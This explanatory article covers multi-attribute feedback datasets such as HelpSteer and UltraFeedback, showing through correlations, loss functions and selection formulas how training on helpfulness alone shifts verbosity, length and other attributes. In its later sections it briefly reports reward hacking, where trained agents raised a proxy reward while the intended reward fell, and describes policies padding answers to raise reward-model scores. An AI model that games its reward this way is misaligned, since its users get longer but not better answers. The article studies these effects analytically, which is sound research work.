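# Training on one attribute of multi-attribute feedback: what models learn about the others

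## What do multi-attribute datasets record, and how is a model trained on them?

Developers train chat models partly on feedback. People or another language model judge a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Most feedback datasets record one overall judgment per answer or comparison. Multi-attribute datasets record separate ratings of each answer on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. A developer who has all these ratings may still train on only one, most often helpfulness. That one is the target attribute, and the rest are untargeted. Because the ratings correlate, a model trained on the target may also learn some of the untargeted attributes, so that its scores or answers depend on them even though the training objective doesn't include them.

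*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the guidelines Nvidia gave its annotators. The prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The two answers are "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The guidelines rate them as follows, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
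|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a model is trained only on the helpfulness scores. The one-word answer scores 4 and the sentence scores 3. The two answers are equally correct and coherent and differ only in their ratings for complexity and verbosity, so a model fitted to this case alone might learn that brevity helps. In another case from the same guidelines, the longer answer scores higher. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer lists twenty measures and breaks off mid-word, while the other blames eczema on a tainted soul. The list scores 3 for helpfulness and the other answer scores 1, but the list is also more correct, coherent, complex and verbose. You can't tell from the helpfulness scores alone which of these four differences raised the rating, and thousands of training examples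 are ambiguous in the same way.

### Who rates the answers

Nvidia released the original HelpSteer dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in November 2023. The researchers built it partly because models trained on overall preferences, not split into attributes, can learn incidental patterns in the data, such as favouring long answers regardless of content. They began with 10,459 prompts, many of which included a long text to summarise or rewrite, and had a single Nvidia model write four answers to each. About 200 annotators in the United States, hired through the labelling company Scale AI, rated each answer from 0 to 4 without comparing it to the others. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

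HelpSteer2, from June 2024, is smaller and more carefully checked. It contains 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. People wrote about 6% of the answers, and the rest came from several generations of Nvidia models and the open model Mixtral. At least three annotators rated each answer, and two more were added if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, which makes the two scores easier to compare. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped prompts where those three still differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

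Annotators still agreed more on some attributes than on others. Weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The last filter used only helpfulness scores, but the ordering was much the same in the first round of annotation, before any filtering. A model trained on coherence therefore has a noisier target than one trained on helpfulness.

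*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. It collected four answers to each of about 64,000 instructions from a pool of 17 models, for a total of 255,864 answers. GPT-4 scored the four answers to each instruction together, from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote out its reasons. The dataset has no scores for verbosity or complexity, so anyone who wants to know whether a model trained on it has learned to be wordy must count words.

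Cui and colleagues were concerned about style, so they mixed models of different sizes from the same family to make the same writing style appear at several levels of quality. They also warned that a language model acting as judge may favour answers of a certain length. On 400 comparisons with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with an individual human judge 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The human judges agreed with one another slightly less often than with GPT-4.

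### What the five attributes mean

The two HelpSteer datasets use nearly the same definitions, which come down to this:

| Attribute | What the annotator rates | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall use to the person asking | Misses the essence of the request | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Accuracy, and coverage of everything the instruction requires | Entirely wrong, or task not attempted | Accurate, no necessary detail missing |
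| Coherence | Consistency and clarity, without redundancy | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Level of vocabulary and sentence structure | Children can follow it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Wordiness, given what the prompt leads a user to expect | As short as it can be | Lengthy, wordy or full of extra detail |

This wording already creates some overlap between attributes, because correctness includes completeness, and a complete answer takes more words. In one example from the original guidelines, the task is to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences, and one answer merely copies the passage's opening sentence. That sentence is accurate to the passage but gets 1 out of 4 for correctness, presumably because it leaves out nearly everything a summary needed. It also gets 1 for verbosity, while the two good summaries get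 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity.

A coherent answer does not repeat itself, so an answer that makes every point twice should score higher on verbosity and lower on coherence. Under the guidelines, an answer gets a 4 for verbosity whether the extra length comes from rambling or from rich detail. Two answers of the same length can also deserve different verbosity ratings, depending on the prompt. Verbosity is therefore different from length, which is a count of characters, words or tokens, even though the two usually move together.

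Complexity and verbosity differ from the other three attributes because neither a high nor a low score is better in itself. Unlike a 4 for correctness, a 4 for verbosity describes the answer without praising it. A developer can sensibly maximise correctness, but maximising verbosity would be odd unless users had asked for long answers.

### From ratings to a trained model

Most training methods use a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce answers that score highly.

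A **regression reward model** predicts the ratings themselves. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues start from a pretrained language model, feed it a prompt and an answer, and take the network's internal representation at the end of the answer. A linear layer turns that representation into five numbers, one output (or "head") per attribute. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. With a weight added for each attribute, the loss for one answer is:

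L = Σₖ wₖ · (rₖ(x, y) − aₖ)²

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, rₖ the predicted rating for attribute k and aₖ the annotators' rating. A prediction of 3.5 where the rating is 3 gives a squared error of 0.25. The weights are usually equal, but setting four of the five to zero trains the model on only one attribute.

A **Bradley–Terry reward model** learns from preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt with one marked as preferred. It gives each answer a single score r and treats the difference between scores as the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is:

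L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 on one prompt does not necessarily mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another. Regression scores do not have this problem because they are tied to the rating scale.

The plain loss also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred one answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released direct comparisons that annotators had made alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After rating both answers, they marked one as slightly better, better or much better (m = 1, 2 or 3). The paper tests two ways of using m. The margin loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m), pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, −m · log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), is equivalent to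 counting each comparison m times. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and m is 2, the plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.63 and the margin loss 1.31. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons with a known better answer, scaling raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, while the margin made no overall difference.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the model from which training started. DPO puts the log of their ratio where Bradley–Terry has the reward:

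L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

This loss falls as the policy's probability for the preferred answer, divided by the starting model's, grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer. The constant β sets how strongly a given change in these ratios affects the loss.

**Reinforcement learning** uses the reward model on fresh answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective to maximise is:

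E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty applies to change of any kind and doesn't target a particular attribute, so the policy can still become wordier if that increases the reward.

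The algorithms compare each reward with an expected reward, and differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a similar algorithm, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, which compares the reward for each of four answers with the average reward for the other three.

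In **best-of-n selection**, the policy generates n answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Cui and colleagues tried it with a 13-billion-parameter chat model, UltraLM, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. UltraLM won 76.5% of the time with one sample, 84.6% with the better of two and 91.5% with the best of sixteen. Because the policy's weights don't change, any shift in length or style between one sample and sixteen must come from selecting by reward.

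### Three ways to choose one attribute

"Training on helpfulness" can describe several procedures, and they do not expose the model to the same information.

- **Keep one output.** A developer can train a regression model with a single helpfulness head, as Wang and colleagues did for one of their models, or train all five heads and read only one when scoring. In the five-head version the other ratings have still shaped the shared network.
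- **Build pairs from one column.** The answer with the higher helpfulness rating becomes the preferred one. The resulting pairs can train a Bradley–Terry model or, through DPO, a policy.
- **Condition on one label.** The policy receives the rating as part of its input during training, and a user later asks for a chosen level, as in Nvidia's SteerLM method.

Training can also target a weighted sum of several attributes. For reinforcement learning on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues combined three of the reward model's outputs into one reward: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The reward model had also learned to predict complexity and verbosity, but these had no weight in the sum, so the reinforcement learning stage did not target them.

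The answers are the same whichever procedure the developer picks. An answer chosen for its helpfulness still has a length, a vocabulary and a degree of accuracy, and the model trains on all of these.

### Turning ratings into a preference pair

The two answers about religious comments show how the choice of target attribute changes the training example. Their ratings, in the order of the table, are (4, 4, 4, 0, 0) for "No" and (3, 4, 4, 1, 2) for the full sentence. If the target is helpfulness, "No" is the preferred answer because it scores 4 and the sentence scores 3. If the target is correctness, both score 4, so they don't form a preference pair. If a developer wanted verbose answers and built pairs from the verbosity ratings, the full sentence would be preferred.

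Converting ten numbers into one label loses a good deal:

- **The other columns.** Nothing in the finished pair records that the answers were equally correct, or that they differed by two points in verbosity.
- **The size of the gap.** "No" wins by one point and the eczema list by two, yet the plain Bradley–Terry loss treats the pairs alike.
- **The level.** A pair rated 4 and 3 looks the same as a pair rated 1 and 0, although in the second case both answers are bad.
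- **Ties.** For DPO on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues discarded every pair with equal helpfulness, which left 7,221 out of roughly 10,150 in the training split.

Wang and colleagues report that when annotators compared answers directly, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. A five-point scale is coarse, and two answers can both earn a 3 even when one is clearly better. Less often, in 7.4% of the comparisons, annotators had no overall preference despite a rating gap of at least one point. In early experiments, pairs derived from ratings were comparatively weak training data for Bradley–Terry models. It seems plausible, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize, that people who rate answers one at a time apply different expectations from people who rank them.

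The usual conversion of UltraFeedback into preferences combines each answer's four ratings into one score. Cui and colleagues average the ratings, prefer the answer with the higher average and use the normalised difference as a margin. Suppose one answer scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for helpfulness, another scores 3 and 5, and their remaining ratings are equal. Their averages tie, so the converted data doesn't record that the two attributes favour different answers, each by two points.

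### Which datasets are in use

The main successor from Nvidia, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), replaces separate attribute columns with overall preferences on a scale from −3 to 3. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The guidelines still ask annotators to rate responses on five axes, now from 1 to 5, but the helpfulness rating explicitly takes account of all the other axes and any further quality that matters. For code, annotators also had to consider comments and coding style, not only whether the program works. A developer who trains on these preferences has a single target, but it mixes in other attributes in proportions that the overall preference does not show.

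The older ratings are still used. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two collections from late 2024, merge HelpSteer2 with other data, and Wang and colleagues trained comparison models on both in 2025. They also compare their own dataset with general-purpose sets that include UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer. It is hard to establish how much any of these still mattered to large developers in 2026, because such developers seldom describe their preference data. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta reported 10 million training samples for Llama 3 and gave no further detail.

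## Why do ratings of different attributes move together?

For both HelpSteer datasets, Wang and colleagues report the Pearson correlation between ratings of each attribute and ratings of helpfulness. This correlation is 1 when two ratings rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean rating, HelpSteer | Mean rating, HelpSteer2 |
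|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings are very highly correlated, while verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness. Length in characters follows much the same pattern as verbosity, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.08.

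These tables leave out the six correlations among the other four attributes, such as the one between coherence and correctness. A regression on the original HelpSteer data helps fill this gap. Wang and colleagues found that the four ratings together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, the square of its unrounded correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525, so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. Each contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,120 answers even a tiny contribution would be.

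In HelpSteer, coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, but it adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once you know the correctness rating. This is possible only if coherence and correctness correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The same calculation gives a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 between verbosity and correctness, so wordier answers tended to be rated somewhat more correct.

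We can't tell from these figures why the ratings move together. Answers that are good in one way may also be good in others, or the attributes' definitions may overlap. An annotator's overall impression may also influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. A different mix of answers in the dataset can also strengthen or weaken a correlation, even if annotators judge exactly as before.

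### Real quality and overlapping definitions

A model that understands a question is more likely to answer it both accurately and clearly, and an accurate answer is more useful. Ratings should therefore move together more when the answers come from both strong and weak models. All the answers in HelpSteer came from one model, while those in HelpSteer2 came mostly from models with between 8 billion and 340 billion parameters. Helpfulness ratings varied more in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.98, and correlated more strongly with correctness. This fits the explanation, although the rating procedure also changed.

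The attribute definitions would produce some correlation even if every annotator followed them perfectly. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so anything that improves an answer should raise the helpfulness rating. Some flaws also affect the ratings of several attributes. If a model pads an answer with irrelevant remarks and then repeats them, the annotator should tick "contains irrelevant information" under correctness and "contains repetitions" under coherence, and probably raise the verbosity rating.

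Correctness overlaps most with helpfulness and has the highest correlation with it, while complexity, which concerns only vocabulary and sentence structure, has one of the lowest. But real quality could produce the same ordering, since users need accurate answers more than advanced vocabulary. Narrower ratings would be a better test. HelpSteer2's annotators had separate checkboxes for incorrect and missing information, and an analyst could check whether each is associated with low helpfulness on its own.

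### How the mix of answers changes a correlation

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50 between the two datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger models used for HelpSteer2, which almost always wrote coherent answers. If almost every answer gets a 4 for coherence, that rating can't explain why some answers are more helpful than others, even though an incoherent answer would still be useless. *PREVis* (2024) found a similar pattern when people rated the readability of charts. Ratings of different aspects correlated less for the charts expected to be easiest to read, possibly because people gave those charts the maximum rating more often.

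You can check this explanation using slopes. The slope is the difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in another attribute. You can calculate it from the published figures by multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by the attribute's standard deviation.

| Attribute | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Slope, HelpSteer | Slope, HelpSteer2 |
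|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

A one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. The correlation between the two still fell because coherence varied less and helpfulness varied more, as Wang and colleagues suspected. They also conclude from the lower correlations that complexity and verbosity influenced annotators less in HelpSteer2. The slopes, meaning the difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in each attribute, support this only for verbosity. Random error flattens slopes, so some of the others may have risen because HelpSteer2's ratings contain less of it. That would make the drop for verbosity stronger evidence that it influenced annotators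 less.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Answers in HelpSteer2 were three times as long on average (1,493 characters against 497), and extra detail is probably worth less in an answer that is already long. The prompts were different too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select training data, that the two datasets also differ in their annotators and rating procedure, and say they cannot separate these influences.

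Annotators may have considered verbosity even if its correlation with helpfulness is near zero. On the HelpSteer2 scale, a 2 means that the length is about right for the prompt. If annotators marked down both terse and rambling answers, helpfulness would peak in the middle of the scale, and a linear correlation would miss the relationship. Pooling all prompts can also hide agreement within pairs. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.095 between complexity and helpfulness on HelpSteer, yet the two attributes favour different answers in only 20% of pairs.

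### How disagreement between annotators limits a correlation

Random error in ratings normally weakens correlations. If the errors in two ratings are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects the answers and not the annotator. Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of it. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report agreement at three stages, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa:

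| Attribute | First collection | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Even if the true correlation between helpfulness and coherence were 1, one annotator's coherence ratings would correlate with another's helpfulness ratings at no more than about 0.28 if agreement were as low as in the first collection. With the final agreement figures, the limit is about 0.58. Averaging three annotators' ratings raises this limit, but a low correlation for coherence may still partly reflect annotators' disagreement about what is coherent.

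Agreement improved for several reasons. Nvidia and Scale AI clarified unclear cases in the guidelines, such as whether coherence should take account of earlier turns in a conversation. Scale AI removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers and Scale AI also discarded about half of all annotations. Keeping the ratings that agree most will raise measured agreement even if nobody judges any better. For the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.84 just by keeping the closest three judgments for each task and dropping the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart.

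By the same formula, correctness and helpfulness ratings seem to share some error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of the three-annotator average for helpfulness at 0.73 in HelpSteer2's training data. If errors were independent, the correlation could be at most √0.73, or about 0.85, even if correctness ratings contained no error. Using the final kappa values for both attributes raises the cap to about 0.92. The reported correlation is 0.94, above both caps.

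Annotators who overrate an answer's helpfulness probably tend to overrate its correctness too. A halo effect would cause this, and so would a simple oversight, because an annotator who misses a false statement has reason to score both attributes too high.

### The halo effect

Researchers who study exam marking have long tried to measure halo. This is difficult because a good writer may really have better arguments, grammar and organisation than a poor one. You would expect high correlations between these scores even from a perfectly fair marker, so the correlations alone can't prove halo.

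In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove the real differences first. The study audited language models as essay markers, and its hypotheses and analysis were registered before data collection. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, each from 0 to 200. A statistical model then estimated each essay's overall quality, each marker's severity and each competency's difficulty, and used these to predict every score. The residual is the difference between a score and its prediction.

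Suppose the predicted score is 120 on all five competencies and a marker gives 160 on all five. Every residual is then +40. If a marker's residuals often rise and fall together, the marker seems to be reacting to the essay as a whole, beyond what the essay's estimated quality explains. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between residuals for different competencies.

The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the AI markers and were 0.64 for the human scores. After the adjustment, the AI markers' correlations averaged 0.26. Sunkavalli compared this with an average of 0.15 for trained human markers on a different set of essays, written in English. The registered hypothesis required a gap of more than 0.10, and the observed gap exceeded that threshold by 0.016.

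That comparison mixed two languages and two scoring schemes. Sunkavalli therefore had the AI markers score the same English essays as the humans, on the same traits, and the result reversed.

| Essays compared | Residual correlation, AI markers | Residual correlation, human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (AI) and English (human) | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same English essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
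| Same English essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI marker showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not preregistered and was made after the first result was known.

The same human scores gave residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the AI markers. This may be because the AI markers outnumbered the humans and so dominated the estimate of each essay's quality. A human who disagreed with them about an essay would then have residuals in the same direction on every trait, which looks like halo. Whatever the reason, a residual correlation depends on who else is in the panel, so you can't safely compare figures from different studies.

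A simpler experiment gives more direct evidence. Six of the cheaper AI markers scored each competency in a separate call instead of scoring them all in one response. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six markers improved. Both conditions used the same essays, so real differences in quality can't explain the drop. At least for these models, scoring the competencies together made the scores more correlated.

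HelpSteer's annotators also rated all five attributes of an answer together, so the same thing could have happened there. One could check by correlating one person's correctness ratings with another person's helpfulness ratings for the same answers. An impression that only one person has can't raise that correlation, but one that most people share still could, such as a good impression made by a confident tone.

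### Comparing human and AI ratings

Attribute scores seem to move together more closely when a model assigns them. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 for three pairs of attributes in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. For HelpSteer's attributes, it reports correlations with helpfulness of 0.98 for correctness and 0.91 for coherence, compared with 0.85 and 0.63 in the human ratings. The higher correlations appear to come from a reward model's scores for another model's answers, so both the rater and the answers differ from the human study, and the gap can't be attributed to AI rating alone. The paper also suggests that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback are more strongly related to length than the human scores in HelpSteer.

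AI scores also depend more on the prompt than human ratings do. In HelpSteer2's validation data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that human helpfulness ratings for two answers to the same prompt were no more alike than ratings for answers to different prompts. The estimated share of variation between prompts was −0.01, effectively zero. For six reward models, it was between 0.34 and 0.64. For two general-purpose models acting as judges, it was 0.46 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 0.50 (Claude Haiku 5.5).

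If certain prompts raise an AI rater's scores on every attribute, those scores will correlate across a dataset even if the rater distinguishes the attributes well when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured only helpfulness, so they did not test whether this happens. The human figure may be unusually low because annotators rated both answers one after the other, which could have encouraged them to spread their scores. In the original HelpSteer, where annotators rated each answer separately, differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation. The share was still higher for the reward models and AI judges on that dataset, at 45% to 65%.

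### When amount influences a rating of something else

A rating can also vary with an attribute that annotators weren't asked to consider. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well the summaries of 290 Bangla sentences captured the emotion, on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings.

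Models that used more emojis scored higher, by about 0.16 points per extra emoji. The average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the models' average ratings. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart, about the difference associated with two extra emojis.

More emojis might actually express an emotion better, so the researchers also looked at 2,599 cases in which two models had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence. In these cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first, and the new ranking barely correlated with the original (a rank correlation of 0.12). The original ranking was therefore a poor measure of which model chose its emojis best.

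The preference for more emojis came mainly from one annotator. Each extra emoji was associated with a rating 0.33 points higher from that annotator and 0.09 points higher from another, while the third showed no clear preference. The three also barely agreed beyond chance about individual summaries. The 78.7% estimate is fragile because it rests on three annotators and eight models, and it describes only differences between models, which made up less than 1% of all the variation in ratings. Differences between annotators matter in larger datasets too. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness is an average over about 1,000 people, some of whom may like long answers while others dislike them.

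### What annotators said they were judging

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference explained each choice in writing, typically in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues searched 6,618 of these explanations for words associated with each attribute, such as "accurate" or "concise". They also asked an Nvidia language model whether each explanation discussed the attribute.

| Attribute | Justifications with a matching keyword | Justifications that discuss it, according to the language model |
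|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The two methods give very different totals but a similar order, with helpfulness and correctness well ahead and complexity last. Annotators mentioned style, such as being friendly or persuasive, in 5.9% of justifications, and matching the user's views or way of writing in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take these low percentages as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance.

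Nearly a quarter of justifications discuss verbosity, although its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06. This could happen if annotators praised detail in some answers and complained of padding in others, because the effects would cancel out, but the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism.

These explanations aren't a reliable record of what actually influenced people. The guidelines told annotators to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to penalise unnecessary verbosity, so someone who liked an answer for its friendly tone had good reason to mention its accuracy instead. Annotators may also be unaware of a halo effect and so unable to report it. And the analysis used one justification per comparison, always from an annotator who agreed with the overall verdict, so it leaves out the reasons of those who disagreed.

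An example in the guidelines shows how hard it is to interpret annotators' reasons. Two answers correctly explain photosynthesis, and in the sample justification the annotator prefers the much longer one for its style, formatting and "additional facts". Elsewhere, the guidelines tell annotators to choose the shorter answer if two are otherwise tied. The extra facts may have made the longer answer more complete, which counts towards correctness, or the annotator may just have been impressed by its length. Either would lead to the same choice and could lead to the same written explanation. A better test would be to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and see whether the ratings change.

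## Why would a model learn about attributes its target does not name?

When two ratings are correlated, a model trained on one will probably learn about the other, though it doesn't have to. Selecting answers by the target attribute also selects whatever tends to accompany it. A model that judges the target imperfectly can improve its predictions by using other attributes as clues. And the data may lack the comparisons that would show which attribute raters cared about. The calculations below that use HelpSteer's figures are illustrations that put published correlations into simple formulas. They don't measure what any trained model did.

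### Selecting on one attribute shifts the others

Biologists have a formula for how selection on one trait affects others. *Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) gives the example of a population in which only height affects which individuals reproduce. If shorter individuals reproduce more, the parents will also weigh less than average, because height and weight correlate. Biologists call the difference between the parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average the selection differential. It equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, as *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) sets out.

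The same arithmetic applies when someone picks the most helpful of several answers. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the average of another attribute changes by:

shift = r × i × σ

Here r is the attribute's correlation with helpfulness, σ is its standard deviation, and i is the selection strength, meaning how many standard deviations the chosen answer lies above the average for helpfulness. For the best of four answers, i averages 1.03. In HelpSteer, verbosity therefore rises by 0.2555 × 1.03 × 0.9287, or about 0.24 points. The correlations and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues published give these shifts:

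| Attribute | Shift with HelpSteer's figures | Shift with HelpSteer2's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (selected) | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Correctness | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Verbosity | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 86 | 93 |

Verbosity rises five times as much with HelpSteer's figures as with HelpSteer2's, but length rises by about the same number of characters in both. Length correlates less with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 but varies far more between answers. The increase in length is 17% of the average answer's length in HelpSteer and 6% in HelpSteer2.

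The formula assumes that ratings have no ceiling, which is false for HelpSteer2. Correctness averages 2.96 there, so a rise of 1.23 would take it past the maximum of 4, and the real shift must be smaller. The formula also assumes that correlations pooled over all prompts hold among answers to a single prompt, because selection is between those answers. Finally, it assumes that annotators' ratings decide which answer wins, and a reward model would choose less accurately.

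Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works similarly. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward divided by β, the penalty's weight. If the reward and another attribute are jointly normal, the attribute's average shifts by their covariance divided by β. With HelpSteer's helpfulness rating as the reward and β = 1, verbosity rises by 0.23 points, nearly the same as for the best of four. Doubling β would halve this shift, but any attribute that covaries with the reward would still move.

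These formulas use correlations among the starting model's answers, and those correlations may change during training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared the reward that agents were trained on with the one their designers wanted. The selection formula predicts that both rewards will rise if they correlate positively, but in some of the experiments the intended reward fell anyway. This reward hacking was worst when the correlation was negative and absent when it was strongly positive. The selection formula therefore predicts the early steps of training better than the end of a long run.

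### A noisy judge of quality has a use for length

So far the score has contained only the target. A trained reward model has to estimate the target from text, and length can help it do so even if raters give no credit for length.

Suppose quality Q and length L each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with correlation r. The labels are pure quality. The model reads length exactly but sees quality only through a noisy signal, X = Q + e, where the error e is independent of everything else and has variance s². The model predicts quality as aX + bL. Least squares leaves a prediction error that is uncorrelated with both X and L, which gives two equations:

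a(1 + s²) + br = 1

ar + b = r

From the second equation, b = r(1 − a). Substituting this into the first gives the two weights:

a = (1 − r²) / (1 + s² − r²)

b = s²r / (1 + s² − r²)

HelpSteer's correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is 0.2555, which gives a weight on length of 0.13 when the noise variance is 1. With the same noise, HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.06 gives a weight of 0.03. Using HelpSteer's character counts instead of its verbosity ratings lowers the correlation to 0.20 and the weight to 0.10. Without noise the weight is zero in every case, because length adds no information about quality when the model can observe quality directly.

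The noise variance of 1 is arbitrary, and the weights depend on it. At a variance of 4, the weight on length rises to 0.21, above the weight on the quality signal, which falls to 0.19. A reward model that judges quality poorly should therefore rely on length more than one that judges it well, even if both train on identical labels.

Using length is not a mistake by the standard of the training loss. In the first example it cuts the mean squared error from 0.500 to 0.483. The trouble is what happens when someone selects answers by the resulting score. Under the same assumptions, choosing the best of four gives the following average gains, in standard deviations:

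| Answers scored by | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Noisy quality signal alone | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Noisy signal and length, best weights | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Adding length to the noisy score nearly doubles the growth in length but barely improves quality. A policy that learns to pad its answers does even worse, because padding raises the score by 0.13 per standard deviation of extra length without improving quality.

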